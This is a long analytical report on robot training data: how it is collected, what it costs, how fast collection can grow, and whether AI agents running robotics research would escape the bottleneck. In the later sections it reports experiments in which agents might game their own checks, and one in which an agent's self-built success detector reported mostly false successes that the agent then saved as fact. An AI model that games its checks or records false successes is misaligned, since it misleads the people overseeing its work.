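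### A test that could settle the amount

How much data is enough depends on what counts as a capable robot. One reasonable definition is a robot that completes 95 percent of 100 household jobs in homes it has never seen, with no more than an hour of robot data for each job. People outside the developer's company should choose the jobs and keep them secret until training ends, so that the developer can't collect pretraining data for them.

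The developer would then pretrain models on 10,000, 30,000, 100,000, 300,000 and 1 million hours, with each set containing the smaller ones. The robot data and later training would stay the same. At each amount, the developer should try several model sizes and keep the best, because a model that is too small would hide the benefit of more data. In a second series of runs, the developer would hold the total at 100,000 hours and vary the number of homes and workplaces from 100 to 10,000, to separate the effect of variety from that of volume.

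Before testing the largest model, the team should publish a forecast based on the four smaller ones. Extending the line in *EgoScale* to a million hours, for example, gives an error of about 0.003, a fifth of its value at 20,000 hours. If the largest model missed its forecast, that would show that the curve bends. The final measure should be the share of jobs completed, tested in about 400 trials per model. At a success rate near 95 percent, the uncertainty would be about 2 percentage points either way.

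NVIDIA already holds a million hours of suitable recordings. The 100,000 hours it has released would let other laboratories run the lower half of the test. The main costs would be computing and robot trials.

How quickly failures fall as data grows would matter more than any single score. Suppose the failure rate fell from 40 percent at 10,000 hours of data to 20 percent at 100,000 and 10 percent at a million. On that trend, a robot would reach 95 percent success at 10 million hours but would need about 2 billion to reach 99 percent, more than twice Goldberg's figure. If the failure rate instead fell to 10 percent at 100,000 hours and 2.5 percent at a million, the robot would reach 99 percent success at under 5 million hours, and Goldberg's figure would be almost 200 times too high.

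## How fast collection can grow

Estimates of how much data a capable robot needs run from about 11,000 hours to Goldberg's 876 million. How long either would take to record depends on three quantities:

useful hours per year = recording units × hours in use × usable share

A recording unit is a robot or a person with recording equipment. Hours in use are the hours each unit works in a year, including preparation and failed takes. The usable share is the fraction of those hours that yields data fit for training.

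### What one unit can record in a year

| Recording unit | Hours in use | Usable share | Useful hours per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated robot | 1,875 | 37.5 percent | 700 |
| Autonomous robot with a supervisor | 1,875 | 50 percent | 940 |
| Deployed robot | 4,800 | 3.6 percent | 170 |
| Person with a handheld gripper | 1,500 | 70 percent | 1,050 |

The teleoperated robot has one operator, who works 7.5 hours a day, 250 days a year. The usable share of those hours comes from Zheng, Chen and colleagues, whose operators worked 64 hours to produce 24 hours of demonstrations. The autonomous robot works the same hours because its supervisor has to be present, and half of that time is assumed to be useful. One person supervising four such robots would oversee about 3,750 useful hours a year.

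The deployed robot works 16 hours a day for 300 days, or 4,800 hours. Only the time when a person has taken over counts as usable, because the rest is treated as routine. That time was 3.6 percent of the shift that Ultra reported, which gives about 173 usable hours. Counting the routine work too would give 28 times as much. *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* leans towards counting only the time when a person has taken over.

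The person with the gripper records for six hours a day, 250 days a year. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (Yi, 2026) gives a small example of how much recorded data is usable. Yi spent about 30 minutes recording chores such as wiping tables for Maniformer, AgiBot's data subsidiary, which accepted a little over 20 minutes of it.

On these assumptions, collecting a million useful hours a year would take about 950 people with grippers, 1,070 autonomous robots, 1,420 teleoperated robots or 5,800 deployed robots. Better shifts and controls could raise a teleoperated robot's output by a factor of at most about 12, because a year has 8,760 hours and the usable share can't exceed 100 percent. Any further growth has to come from more robots and more operators.

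Real collection sites may do much worse than the table. In *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*, the newsletter insidecm used press visits to AgiBot's data factory to estimate yields. In June 2025 a reporter saw one station complete about 200 clips in a day. At the AgiBot World average of 10.7 seconds per clip, that is 36 minutes of data, or 8 percent of a 7.5-hour shift. The whole factory had made about a million clips in nine months. If it had 100 robots, each averaged only 6.6 minutes of data per day.

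AgiBot's later total of 200,000 hours, reported by the Maniformer team, is hard to reconcile with these yields. At 36 minutes a day each, 200 robots would need more than four and a half years to record that much. AgiBot may have become more efficient or used many more robots elsewhere, or its "collection hours" may include time between clips.

### Dataset sizes from 2015 to 2026

| Year | Robot data | Hours | Human recordings | Hours |
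|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Pinto and Gupta's grasping robot | 700 | – | – |
| 2018 | QT-Opt | 800 | – | – |
| 2019 | RoboTurk's real arms | 111 | – | – |
| 2023 | Google's waste sorters | 9,527 | – | – |
| 2024 | π0 | About 10,000 | UMI's cup task | 12 |
| 2025 | AgiBot World | 2,976 | GEN-0 | 270,000 |
| 2026 | Maniformer | Over 200,000 | NVIDIA's Human-1M | 1 million |

The doubling time between two totals is

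doubling time = time elapsed × ln 2 / ln(later total / earlier total)

From 2015 to 2026, the robot figures doubled every 16 months on average. The doubling time was about 28 months up to 2024 and has been under six months since then. Part of this acceleration may come from comparing projects that count their hours differently.

Human recordings grew from 270,000 hours in November 2025 to a million in November 2026, a doubling time of a little over six months. Starting from UMI's 12 hours in 2024 would give a doubling time of two months, but that figure is meaningless because Chi and colleagues were testing a device, not trying to build a large dataset. The choice of starting point can change the estimated growth rate by a factor of three. Most of these totals come from different organisations, so they don't show how fast any one organisation can expand its collection.

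### Two projections from the same two figures

Generalist's figures are easier to compare because one company made both measurements. It had 270,000 hours of data in November 2025 and over 500,000 when it announced *GEN-1* five months later. These figures fit either exponential growth with a doubling time of 5.6 months or a steady rate of about 10,600 hours a week, only slightly above the 10,000 a week it reported in November.

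If Generalist's total keeps doubling every 5.6 months, it will reach 876 million hours in about five years. At the steady rate, that would take about 1,600 years.

Neither projection is a forecast, because two data points can't distinguish a curve from a straight line. Under the doubling projection, the company would collect half of the total in the last six months, at about 18 million hours a week, which would take nearly 900,000 people recording at the rate in the first table. The steady projection assumes the company never adds another device, although it described its collection as accelerating. By December 2026, the doubling projection gives about 1.3 million hours and the steady projection about 870,000, so one new total from Generalist would rule out at least one of them.

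### Wages and the cost of an hour

Hiring people to make recordings is cheap in China. The Standard's *China’s embodied AI boom fuels demand for human collected training data* reports that companies offer about 20 yuan an hour (just under $3) for recording with UMI-style grippers. Yi describes a clothing factory that paid its sewing workers an extra 10 yuan an hour to wear cameras during their normal shifts.

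Maniformer's platform advertised up to 45 yuan, but the base rate was 20 yuan per accepted hour, with bonuses for people who recorded a lot in one day. It also charged 19 to 39 yuan a day to rent the equipment. Someone who recorded for six hours, had 70 percent accepted and received no bonus would keep 45 to 65 yuan for the day.

These rates will probably rise if every company recruits at once, but companies can look for cheaper labour first. In Yicai Global's *Ordinary Folk in China Are Helping to Train Robots*, the head of the data company Boyue Tech predicts that collection jobs will move to smaller cities, where land and labour cost less.

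Teleoperation can't spread its labour over several robots. According to insidecm, AgiBot had at least one collector for each of its 200 machines, and a site in Shandong had 33 collectors for 31 robots. The newsletter combined wages of 21 to 26 yuan an hour with the price of a humanoid from the Chinese maker Leju, 308,100 yuan, spread over three years. It then calculated what each usable hour costs at the two AgiBot yields:

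| Yield per robot per day | Labour | Robot | Total per usable hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 minutes | 265 to 416 yuan | 473 yuan | About 740 to 890 yuan |
| 6.6 minutes | 1,431 to 2,244 yuan | 2,555 yuan | About 3,990 to 4,800 yuan |

Teleoperated data sells for 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, so insidecm suspects that China's data factories lose money. That conclusion depends almost entirely on how much of the collected data is usable. With the 37.5 percent usable share that Zheng, Chen and colleagues achieved, the same calculation gives a cost of about 160 yuan per usable hour, which would leave a comfortable margin even after paying for checking and rent.

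Recordings also have to be prepared for training. EconoTimes cites an unnamed industry expert who told the publication ChinaTalk that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare. These figures can't apply to the ordinary market if Yi is right that data recorded without robots sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour. The expert may have meant footage made to order, with detailed labels and reconstructed hand movements. It is plausible that processing such footage costs more than paying the person who wears the camera, but one anonymous estimate is weak evidence that preparation costs at least five times as much as capture.

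### Robot supply

In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids and 570,000 robotic arms in 2025. They put the doubling time for annual output at six months for humanoids and eight years for arms. Denain and Rivière distrust the humanoid trend because the numbers are small and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing.

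The trend has continued so far. The Standard reports that China shipped 23,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. Compared with worldwide production in 2025, that figure again implies a doubling time of about six months.

Data collection accounts for much of the demand for humanoids. The Economist's *China will struggle to make money from humanoid robots* cites estimates that up to 70 percent of the humanoids made in China in that half-year, or around 13,000, may have gone to training centres, most of them state-backed. If each robot recorded 700 useful hours a year, together they could record about 9 million. Yet Zhang (2026), in *Beijing-based humanoid robotics open-source dataset hits 20m global downloads*, quotes an industry estimate that China has only about 500,000 hours of compliant physical-interaction data in total. Many of the robots are probably too new to have recorded much,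 or spend most of their time idle.

Denain and Rivière also consider what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand surged. They look at earlier shocks, such as the Second World War, when American fighter production went from growing 1.25-fold a year to growing 2.8-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiplier rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2.

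Denain and Rivière then checked whether factories and suppliers could keep up. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision reducers, gears that convert a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. Suppliers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and the humanoid in Denain and Rivière's model needs six. Existing output would support at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought these reducers. Making reducers doesn't require the clean rooms that making computer chips does, so Denain and Rivière expect supply to expand by 10 to 30 times if demand surges.

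Building factories adds further delay. A well-funded company could build one in China in six to nine months, while a new plant in the West usually takes two years or more. Refitting an American car plant could cut that to six to ten months.

If the surge began at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think the world could be making humanoids at these annual rates by the end of 2030:

| Humanoids per year | Their assessment |
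|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer supply expands aggressively and factories open on schedule |
| Over 15 million | Possible only if things go unusually well |

Those rates are of limited use for predicting data collection, because the surge starts when robots can already do most manual work, and by then developers would have solved most of the data problem. The period before the surge matters more. Denain and Rivière expect production to reach about 200,000 humanoids a year by the end of 2027 on current trends. The robots built in one year at that rate could record 140 million useful hours annually, but they would need 200,000 operators. Developers can also collect data with pairs of simple arms, like the $8,000 stations used for ABC-130K. They therefore seem more likely to run short of operators or money than of robots.

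### Sites and variety

Repetition adds little, so collectors also need varied places to record. Zhang reports that more than 70 robot training grounds were operating in China by the end of June 2026, with another 46 planned or under construction. But these are mostly artificial settings, and the head of the robot developer Unbounded Dynamics complains in Yicai Global's *China’s Embodied AI Boom Runs Into Data Quality Bottleneck* (2026) that they lack the complexity of real factories and shops.

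Finding real settings becomes harder as collections grow. The main *EgoScale* dataset contains 20,854 hours from 9,869 scenes, or about two hours per scene. To keep that variety, a collection of 876 million hours would need more than 400 million scenes. At Xiaomi's ratio of roughly 59 hours per scenario, it would need about 15 million scenarios, still far more than any company has arranged. Two data vendors in Guangdong told Rest of World that they were working with dozens of factories.

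Crowdsourcing can reach homes much faster, because each new recruit adds another kitchen and set of belongings. Figure, an American humanoid maker, launched a platform called Index in August 2026 that pays people to film their chores. By October its app had over 1.26 million downloads, and users in 112 countries had uploaded 37.5 million videos, according to Yi. The amount of footage depends on the average length of a video. It would be about 104,000 hours if the average were ten seconds, and more than 3 million if it were five minutes.

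### Checking, labelling and uploading

Yi points out that collectors, platforms and buyers count usable time differently. A person may record for an hour, the platform may approve 40 minutes, and the buyer may then reject part of that because the movements are incomplete or don't match the order. By then, the seller has already paid for the work. Published pass rates are therefore hard to interpret without knowing who applied the test and when. The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, a large state-supported developer, reports a pass rate above 95 percent, whereas Takanami and colleagues kept only about a fifth of their recorded hours for training.

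Automatic labelling can replace much of the manual work, as it did at Xiaomi, but its errors may be hard to find. The Beijing centre processes each day's recordings overnight and can deliver them the next day.

Network capacity is a nuisance at this scale. Generalist laid dedicated internet lines to some of its collection sites, built its own upload machines and used about 10,000 processor cores to handle the recordings. It had compressed dozens of petabytes by November 2025. If the total was 27 petabytes for 270,000 hours, each hour took up 100 gigabytes before compression. Uploading 10,000 hours a week at that size would require a constant 13 gigabits a second.

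Training capacity also has to grow with collection. Generalist's system could process 6.85 years of recordings per day, so one pass through 270,000 hours took about four and a half days. At that speed, one pass through 876 million hours would take 40 years. More computers would shorten that time, but a company that greatly expanded its collection would have to pay for a similar expansion in storage and training.

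### Data made for one buyer's robot

The hours of data that different companies collect can't simply be added together. According to Yi, some buyers want raw video for pretraining, while others want precise movement data matched to their own robot. Exclusive contracts prevent some of this robot-specific data from being resold, and recordings made for one robot can be much less useful on another.

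The Beijing centre illustrates the problem for robot data, with more than 150 robots in 40 configurations, or about four of each. If its nearly 30,000 delivered hours were spread evenly, each configuration would have about 750. Gasgoo's *Tech Giants Turn to “Crowdsourced Data Collection” to Train Robots* (2026) cites an estimate that making a single skill good enough for customers takes 2,000 to 5,000 hours. That estimate is probably much too high for a well-pretrained model, since GEN-1 needed about an hour of robot data per task after pretraining on data from people. But until buyers have such models, many will keep ordering new recordings whenever they change a robot's hands or cameras.

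Robot data is tied to the particular machines used to collect it. A common robot design or better transfer between robots would help, but paying more collectors would only produce more data with the same limitation.

### Million-hour plans and what they have delivered

Chinese companies and research centres have announced several plans on the scale of a million hours or more:

| Organisation | Plan | Reported progress |
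|---|---|---|
| JD.com | 5 million hours of human video in one year and 10 million in two, plus 1 million robot hours | First batch of 2,000 annotated hours released in April 2026 |
| Daimon Robotics and China Mobile | 1 million hours a year from 1,000 sets of equipment | First site due to begin regular work in July 2026 |
| Beijing centre | A dataset of 1 million hours | Nearly 30,000 hours delivered to outside clients by September 2026 |
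| Xinghaitu | 1 million hours in 2026 and 10 million over three years | No total reported |
| Maniformer | – | Over 1 million hours recorded without robots by late August 2026 |

JD.com, an online retailer, has the most ambitious plan. It hopes to recruit up to 600,000 people, who would each need to record about 17 hours to reach a total of 10 million hours. It had collected more than the 2,000 hours it released as an initial product, so that figure doesn't show that the plan is failing. Gasgoo reports that JD.com was processing hundreds of thousands of recordings a day in April. At 300,000 a day, the recordings would have to average two and three-quarter minutes for JD.com to collect 5 million hours in a year. If they last ten seconds, like AgiBot's clips, it would collect only about 300,000 hours in that time.

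Daimon's plan is plausible on paper, since it needs 1,000 hours a year from each set of equipment, close to what a person with a gripper collects. The Beijing centre, with 150 teleoperated robots and 100 recording devices that don't need robots, could collect about 210,000 hours a year at the rates in the first table. At that pace, its remaining 970,000 hours would take more than four and a half years.

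Robot makers are also behind their targets. Gasgoo's *The Second Half of Embodied AI* (2026) describes a leading company that had only just passed 100,000 hours of real-world data in the first quarter of 2026 but planned to exceed a million during the year. It would have to collect about 100,000 hours a month for the remaining nine months.

Maniformer has recorded more than a million hours, but with people instead of robots. It had produced 20,000 recording devices by then, so the average was only about 50 hours per device. Many of the devices were presumably new, and they could record far more if enough people used them. None of these organisations has reported a million hours of robot data.

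### What money can speed up

Companies with enough money can quickly hire more collectors and buy more recording devices. TMTPost's *对话Maxinsights* reports that Maxinsights, a Silicon Valley company that pays people to film chores, increased its annualised revenue from $1 million to $250 million in about a year. At Chinese prices of 100 to 300 yuan an hour, $250 million would buy roughly 6 to 18 million hours a year, though American buyers may pay more per hour and get fewer.

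At the same prices, 876 million hours of human recordings would cost about $12 billion to $38 billion. The same amount of teleoperated data would cost $62 billion to $125 billion at 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour. The largest technology companies could afford the human recordings over several years if they were confident the data would work. Storage, uploading and automatic labelling would cost extra, but companies can buy all three.

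Building factories, producing reducers and putting robots to work all take longer, whatever the budget. A co-founder of Robotera, which makes logistics robots, told Yicai Global that a robot should reach about 70 out of 100 in ability before entering a customer's workplace, where it can improve towards 90 or 100. He said the first improvement took months, but later robots in similar jobs might need only weeks. Developers can't collect much deployment data until their robots reach that threshold, and each new kind of workplace may bring another delay.

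Finding out which recordings are worth buying may be the slowest step. A developer has to train a model, run it on real robots and compare it with one trained on different data. Generalist spent eight months training GEN-1.5. A company could instead record millions of hours before seeing the results, but it would risk collecting recordings that have the wrong camera angles, lack sensor readings or show a single task, such as mopping floors, too often.

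Investors' forecasts assume that buyers will keep finding the data worthwhile. In a report cited by Yi, Zheshang Securities predicts that spending on collecting robot training data will rise from 2.1 billion yuan in 2026 to 174.1 billion in 2030, including 102.8 billion for first-person video. Even at 100 yuan an hour, the video budget would buy over a billion hours in 2030 alone, more than Goldberg's total. Buyers are unlikely to spend that much unless the first few million hours produce robots that customers will pay for.

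## Whether AI-run research would meet the same limit

The projections so far assume that people run the research by choosing what to record, training the policies and studying the failures. AI agents can already do parts of this work. If they become much faster at it than people, they might spend most of their time waiting for robots, or they might invent ways of learning that need far less robot data.

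### Faster researchers with the same robots

If a robot takes 25 seconds to fold a towel, a researcher who thinks faster still has to wait 25 seconds to see the result. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* bases its argument on this. An AI company can check on its own computers whether a new AI researcher is better than the last one, but checking whether a new learning method improves robots requires running them, which is slow and expensive. Rapid progress in AI research therefore wouldn't automatically bring equally rapid progress in robotics.

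Hardware adds its own limits. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, while two robot hands that Inference Magazine mentions have 17 and 94 touch sensors. Better training can't recover touch data that the robot never recorded. AI could propose new artificial skins and muscles, but someone would still have to build them and test whether they last through a month of heavy use.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues more broadly that AI systems of every kind get good at what they practise, and that for most work no record of anyone doing it exists in a form they can learn from. Text about a job is a poor substitute, just as commentary on chess games would be a poor way to train a chess program. Better sample efficiency (needing less data to learn) doesn't help if there is no relevant data. Reed doubts simulation can fill the gap, because AI systems doing research shut inside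 a data centre couldn't tell whether their simulated practice was improving the real skill. They would get better at their own tests instead. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

Parts of this argument apply poorly to robots. Reed's most original point is that nobody can simulate what customers want before they have had a chance to choose. That matters for running a company, but whether a robot has put a pin in its hole doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Manual work also no longer lacks data, since NVIDIA alone holds a million hours of recordings of people. The argument is stronger for touch and force, which those recordings mostly leave out.

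SOTA Letters' *Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed* makes the narrower prediction that once pretrained robot models are good enough, further gains will come from reinforcement learning, which needs a fleet of real robots. Developers would then have to test every change on machines that are hard to set up and keep running.

### Learning methods that need less data

The most detailed reply is Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, accepts that automating the whole economy with today's methods would take a huge amount of data. But it expects AI to become superhuman at AI research first, working almost entirely inside data centres, and then to invent learning methods at least as sample-efficient as people. Companies would gather data on the rest of the economy's jobs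 only after that, and they would need far less of it.

Forethought sees four routes to such methods:

- better algorithms for training a model from scratch
- models that learn on the job from what is in their memory, without retraining
- artificial training data that AI generates from a small amount of real data
- a replacement for today's approach to machine learning

GEN-1.5 is an early example of the second route in robotics. It learned short tasks from one demonstration, but only after very large-scale pretraining.

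Forethought argues that learning methods invented on digital tasks could also work on physical ones. A sceptic might doubt this because trained models often cope badly with anything new, but a method can transfer to new tasks even when the models it trains do not. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the same learning method, AlphaZero, mastered both games. The Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, began as a design for text and now also works for images, audio and robot control. Human learning evolved among hunters, yet people can use it to understand string theory. AI companies could do better than evolution by developing a method on some digital tasks, testing it on very different ones and a few physical ones, and repeating this until the method transfers.

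The distinction is sound, but the examples show that a learning method can work in a new field, not that it will need little data there. Robot policies that use Transformers have still needed thousands of hours of recordings. AlphaZero played millions of practice games, which was possible because a computer can simulate chess and Go perfectly. The human example also involves transfer in the opposite direction, from physical skills to abstract ones.

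Both sides agree that the historical evidence is limited. Forethought says it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language-model training has improved, and Reed thinks most of the apparent gains came from better data. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also acknowledges that some technologies may not speed up until there is more physical infrastructure for experiments.

Money could help supply the data still needed. In Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, Tom Davidson of Forethought says, "The market economy will find a way." Reed told Transformer that AI needs data even to master AI research, so a shortage would slow progress before the new learning methods arrived. Forethought partly agrees, saying a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research.

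A reader of Inference Magazine's article suggested that a sufficiently capable AI could avoid much of the problem by operating existing robots directly, without first inventing a better way to train them. People can learn to drive an unfamiliar teleoperated robot in hours, and such an AI should be able to do the same.

### A thousand people recording one job

Forethought illustrates how quickly companies could gather the data by imagining 1,000 people in each job recording their screens and wearing head cameras. It says this would give AI 300 years of experience of each job within four months.

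The calculation is right if a year means a working year. Four months contain about 85 working days, so at eight hours a day each person would record 680 hours and the group 680,000. That is about 78 years of continuous recording, and more than the 500,000 hours Generalist had for all activities combined in April 2026. At the prices Chinese buyers pay for recordings made without robots, the group's recordings would cost roughly $10 million to $29 million.

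The total for the economy depends on how many physical jobs need separate recordings. If, for illustration, 500 jobs did, companies would need 500,000 people and would collect 340 million hours, well under half of Goldberg's 876 million. JD.com alone hopes to recruit up to 600,000 people, so a plan of this size is not implausible. Finding 1,000 willing people in every trade would be harder, and employers might refuse to share what they regard as trade secrets. Forethought expects employers in most competitive industries to agree once one company has automated.

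The example also leaves a wide margin for error. An apprentice who trains full-time for three years gets about 6,000 hours of experience, so 680,000 hours would be enough for a learner that needed 100 times as much. But this assumes that an hour of watching teaches as much as an hour of doing, and a head camera doesn't record what an apprentice plumber feels through the wrench as a joint tightens.

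Head cameras can therefore probably teach a robot the order of steps, the choice of tools and the path of the hands, but not how hard to press. Gloves with force sensors could record some of this, although a robot with few touch sensors might not be able to use the data. Without usable force data, the robot has to find the right force by trial and error. Under Forethought's plan, robots would still need some practice for each physical job, and the amount would depend on how efficiently the new methods learned from it.

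### What the disagreement comes down to

Suppose collecting data takes up a share f of a robotics project. AI researchers cut the amount of data needed by a factor of k and do everything else s times faster. The project then speeds up by

speed-up = 1 / (f/k + (1 − f)/s)

If collection takes half the time and everything else becomes 10 times faster, the project speeds up only 1.8 times when k is 1, meaning that the robots need as much data as before. If AI also cuts the data needed to a tenth, the project speeds up 10 times. The table shows other cases, all with f at one half:

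| Cut in data needed (k) | Other work 10 times faster | Other work 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no cut) | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 18 | 182 |

In the top row, even a very large increase in thinking speed makes little difference. People who expect AI researchers to wait for robots are in effect predicting that k will stay near 1, while Forethought predicts that it will become large.

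The formula does not include the number of robots. A company that can't reduce the amount of data it needs can still collect it sooner with a bigger fleet, subject to the limits on money, operators and production described in the previous section.

It also leaves out testing. A better learner needs fewer examples, but researchers still need enough trials to measure how often it fails. At three minutes each, 400 trials take 20 hours on one robot. If testing took a tenth of the original project's time, the project could never become more than 10 times faster without more robots to share the trials.

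### Coding agents in charge of eight robots

In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) let AI agents run this kind of research on real robots. They built eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, one graphics processor and its own coding agent.

People first helped the agents write safety limits, a reset routine and a success detector for each task. For the detector, people supplied a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and specified how accurate and fast it had to be. The team then locked this software so that the agents couldn't make the task easier. After that, the agents worked alone. They read research papers, chose training methods, rewrote code, ran attempts and studied the results. They also copied good ideas from one another through a shared code repository.

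The resulting policies reached a 99 percent success rate on tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block onto a target, putting pins into 4-millimetre holes and cutting a zip tie. However, each trial allowed up to eight tries. If the tries were independent, a robot with only a 44 percent chance of success on each one would also reach 99 percent over eight. Xiao and colleagues defend the measure on the grounds that a useful robot has to recover from its mistakes, but it isn't comparable with the first-try rates in other experiments.

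Going from one robot to eight made the research only about 2.5 times faster. The time to solve the block task fell from about five hours to two, and the time for the pins fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes.

The team also measured robot utilisation, the share of research time in which a robot is running an experiment. It fell as the fleet grew, because the agents spent more of their time reading about one another's work. Robots also stood idle while agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model to respond. The agents' token use grew faster than the number of robots.

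In this experiment, robots often sat idle waiting for the AI agents, so faster agents would have sped up the research until the robots were always busy. The tasks were also narrow and done at fixed stations, where a few hours of attempts were enough. The experiment doesn't show how long agents would wait if testing each idea took thousands of hours of varied data.

### Seven models and five physical tasks

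In *SEAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a broader test with newer agents. They used seven language models, 330 simulated tasks and five physical ones. The physical tasks were putting a banana in a bowl, pushing a T-shaped block onto an outline, standing a cup upright, stacking cubes and spelling "SEAR" with lettered blocks.

Three of the models worked with real robot arms for up to 12 hours per task. Each began with no saved skills, wrote programs to control the arms and had to learn to reset the scene. A person then set up ten new scenes per task to test the finished program. In separate runs, two of the models stayed in control during the test, looking at new images and choosing what to do next. Those tests used five scenes per task.

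| Model | Practice time for programs | Attempts | Program's score | Score in live control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29 hours | 355 | 70 percent | 66 percent |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60 hours | 597 | 41 percent | 88 percent |
| Claude Opus 5 | 49 hours | 672 | 36 percent | Not tested |

The robots spent only 34 to 42 percent of the session time on attempts. If the thinking and coding between attempts had taken no time, the sessions would have been 2.4 to 2.9 times shorter. To shorten them further, the agents would have needed fewer or shorter attempts, or more robots.

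The table suggests that a better agent can succeed with fewer attempts. Fable made 355, just over half as many as Opus, and its programs scored about twice as high. This gives Forethought some support, but each model had only one practice run, and Fable's runs were shorter partly because a task usually ended after ten successes in a row.

Many failures also had little to do with the amount of data. In 87 of the 116 failed or partial results the *SEAR* team examined, the program had stopped at a limit or rule the agent had set itself, often after a single mishap. Fable's program, for example, limited its reach to 0.49 metres, though tilting the gripper would have extended it to 0.56. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't have removed that limit, but deliberately testing it once might have.

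Other results fit Reed's warning. Six practice runs ended with ten successes in a row, but only one of the resulting programs succeeded in all ten scenes that a person had set up. During practice, the agents had reset the scenes themselves and rarely produced difficult ones. When Opus practised pushing the block, 10 of its 64 starting positions needed a turn of more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the 10 in the test. In one simulated run, Opus built its own success detector from 16 examples. Of the 699 successes the detector reported, 91 percent were false, and Opus saved the detector's result as a fact for later sessions.

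GPT-6 Astra's score in live control supports the view that AI could simply drive existing robots. After 47 hours of practice, it completed most of the tasks without any change to its parameters. But a typical test took 12.8 minutes under live control, compared with 3.8 minutes for a finished program. The tasks also involved solid or fairly stiff objects that are easy to see, and control this slow would have more trouble with a slipping cup or a moving conveyor.

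### Who waits for whom

Thinking takes up a large part of these sessions partly because the agents are doing each task for the first time. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) followed an agent as it gradually turned its decisions into reusable programs. The agent spent 123 minutes computing the robot's actions in its first successful attempt at loading a car, but only 4 minutes in its last attempt. Carrying out the actions still took more than an hour, so faster thinking would have saved little more time.

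Agents can also think while the robot moves. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) compared this with thinking only between movements on five simulated tasks, with one run of each approach per task. Thinking during movement shortened the attempts by 5 to 74 percent.

Research without robots can involve even more waiting. In *Athanor* (2026), agents improving the training of AI models spent 3.6 percent of their session time reasoning and 87 percent waiting for computing jobs. Faster chips and better code can shorten a computing job, but a robot can't wipe a table 1,000 times faster.

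People can keep robots busier than the *SEAR* agents did. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, where people reset the scenes, about two-thirds of the 96 robots were working at any moment. As AI agents think faster and leave robots idle less often, f will rise towards the share of time that physical work needs. A shortage of robot time could therefore matter more later than it does in today's experiments.

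AI-run research can also stall when robot time is plentiful. In *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?*, Wang (2026) ran an agent through 123 rounds of improvement in simulation. Its main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, and it never succeeded. The vision software could find shelves but couldn't tell which was the top one, so the agent wrote thousands of lines of geometric rules that worked only from some viewpoints. Most attempts failed early, so the later steps got little practice. People also had to repair the testing software about twice for every change that passed its tests.

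Wang concludes that the agent was rarely the bottleneck, and that a stronger one would have written the same unhelpful rules faster. That may be too pessimistic, since a stronger agent might have noticed that it needed a different kind of vision model and asked for one. But the experiment shows that fast thinking and easy attempts don't guarantee progress.

### Replacing recording with computing

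The most direct way to raise k is to let robots practise inside a computer. A simulator calculates the result of each movement from the laws of physics, while a world model predicts it from recordings. Either can run many attempts at once. Xiao and colleagues note that Eureka, a system in which a language model writes the scoring rules for robot training, uses thousands of simulated attempts a minute.

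Walking is the best-known success. Engineers know the weight and dimensions of the robot's body, and most contact is between its feet and the ground. They can randomly vary the simulated friction, weight and motor strength so the policy learns to cope with a range that includes the real values. A walking robot can also correct a slightly bad step with the next one.

Handling objects is harder to simulate because small errors can change the outcome. Slightly less friction may make a firm grasp slip, and a towel can bend in many ways. According to SOTA Letters, simulators tend to get contact and soft objects wrong. In the *ENPIRE* experiments, all three coding agents solved the block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed on the real robots. Xiao and colleagues attribute the failures to friction, robot movement and object behaviour that varied between attempts and machines.

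The *SEAR* experiments exposed other things a simulator can miss, such as gripper pads that wore through during practice. The team also found it hard to simulate a 22-joint robot hand accurately. On the real hand, an agent had learned within two and a half hours to type numbers at more than five keys a second. For a task learned that quickly, building a good simulator may take longer than training on the robot.

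Results are better for rigid parts. NVIDIA describes Refinery, a system that learns multi-step assembly from hundreds of simulated scenarios. It succeeded 91 percent of the time in simulation, with comparable results on real robots. Assembly involves a lot of contact, so this weakens the claim that simulation always fails for tasks involving contact. But the shapes of manufactured parts are usually known exactly, unlike those of laundry or food.

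Simulated data also takes time to make, so demonstrations can be scarce even without a physical robot. Before the agents in *SEAR* could train a VLA, they needed successful demonstrations from programs they had written. The slowest simulator produced about a seventh as many attempts per hour as a faster one. On the slowest simulator's tasks, the VLA succeeded 21 percent of the time on those with fewer than 50 demonstrations and 94 percent on those with at least 300. Harder tasks produce fewer successful demonstrations, so the difference isn't all due to the amount of data.

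With world models, researchers don't have to write down the physics of cloth, but they still need real recordings, and results from Yin and colleagues suggest that these should include failures. A policy that practises in a flawed world model may also learn to exploit its errors. A world model therefore saves robot time only if the practice it replaces would take longer than recording the data needed to train and check it. The saving could be large if the model served hundreds of tasks, but there might be none if it were built for a single task.

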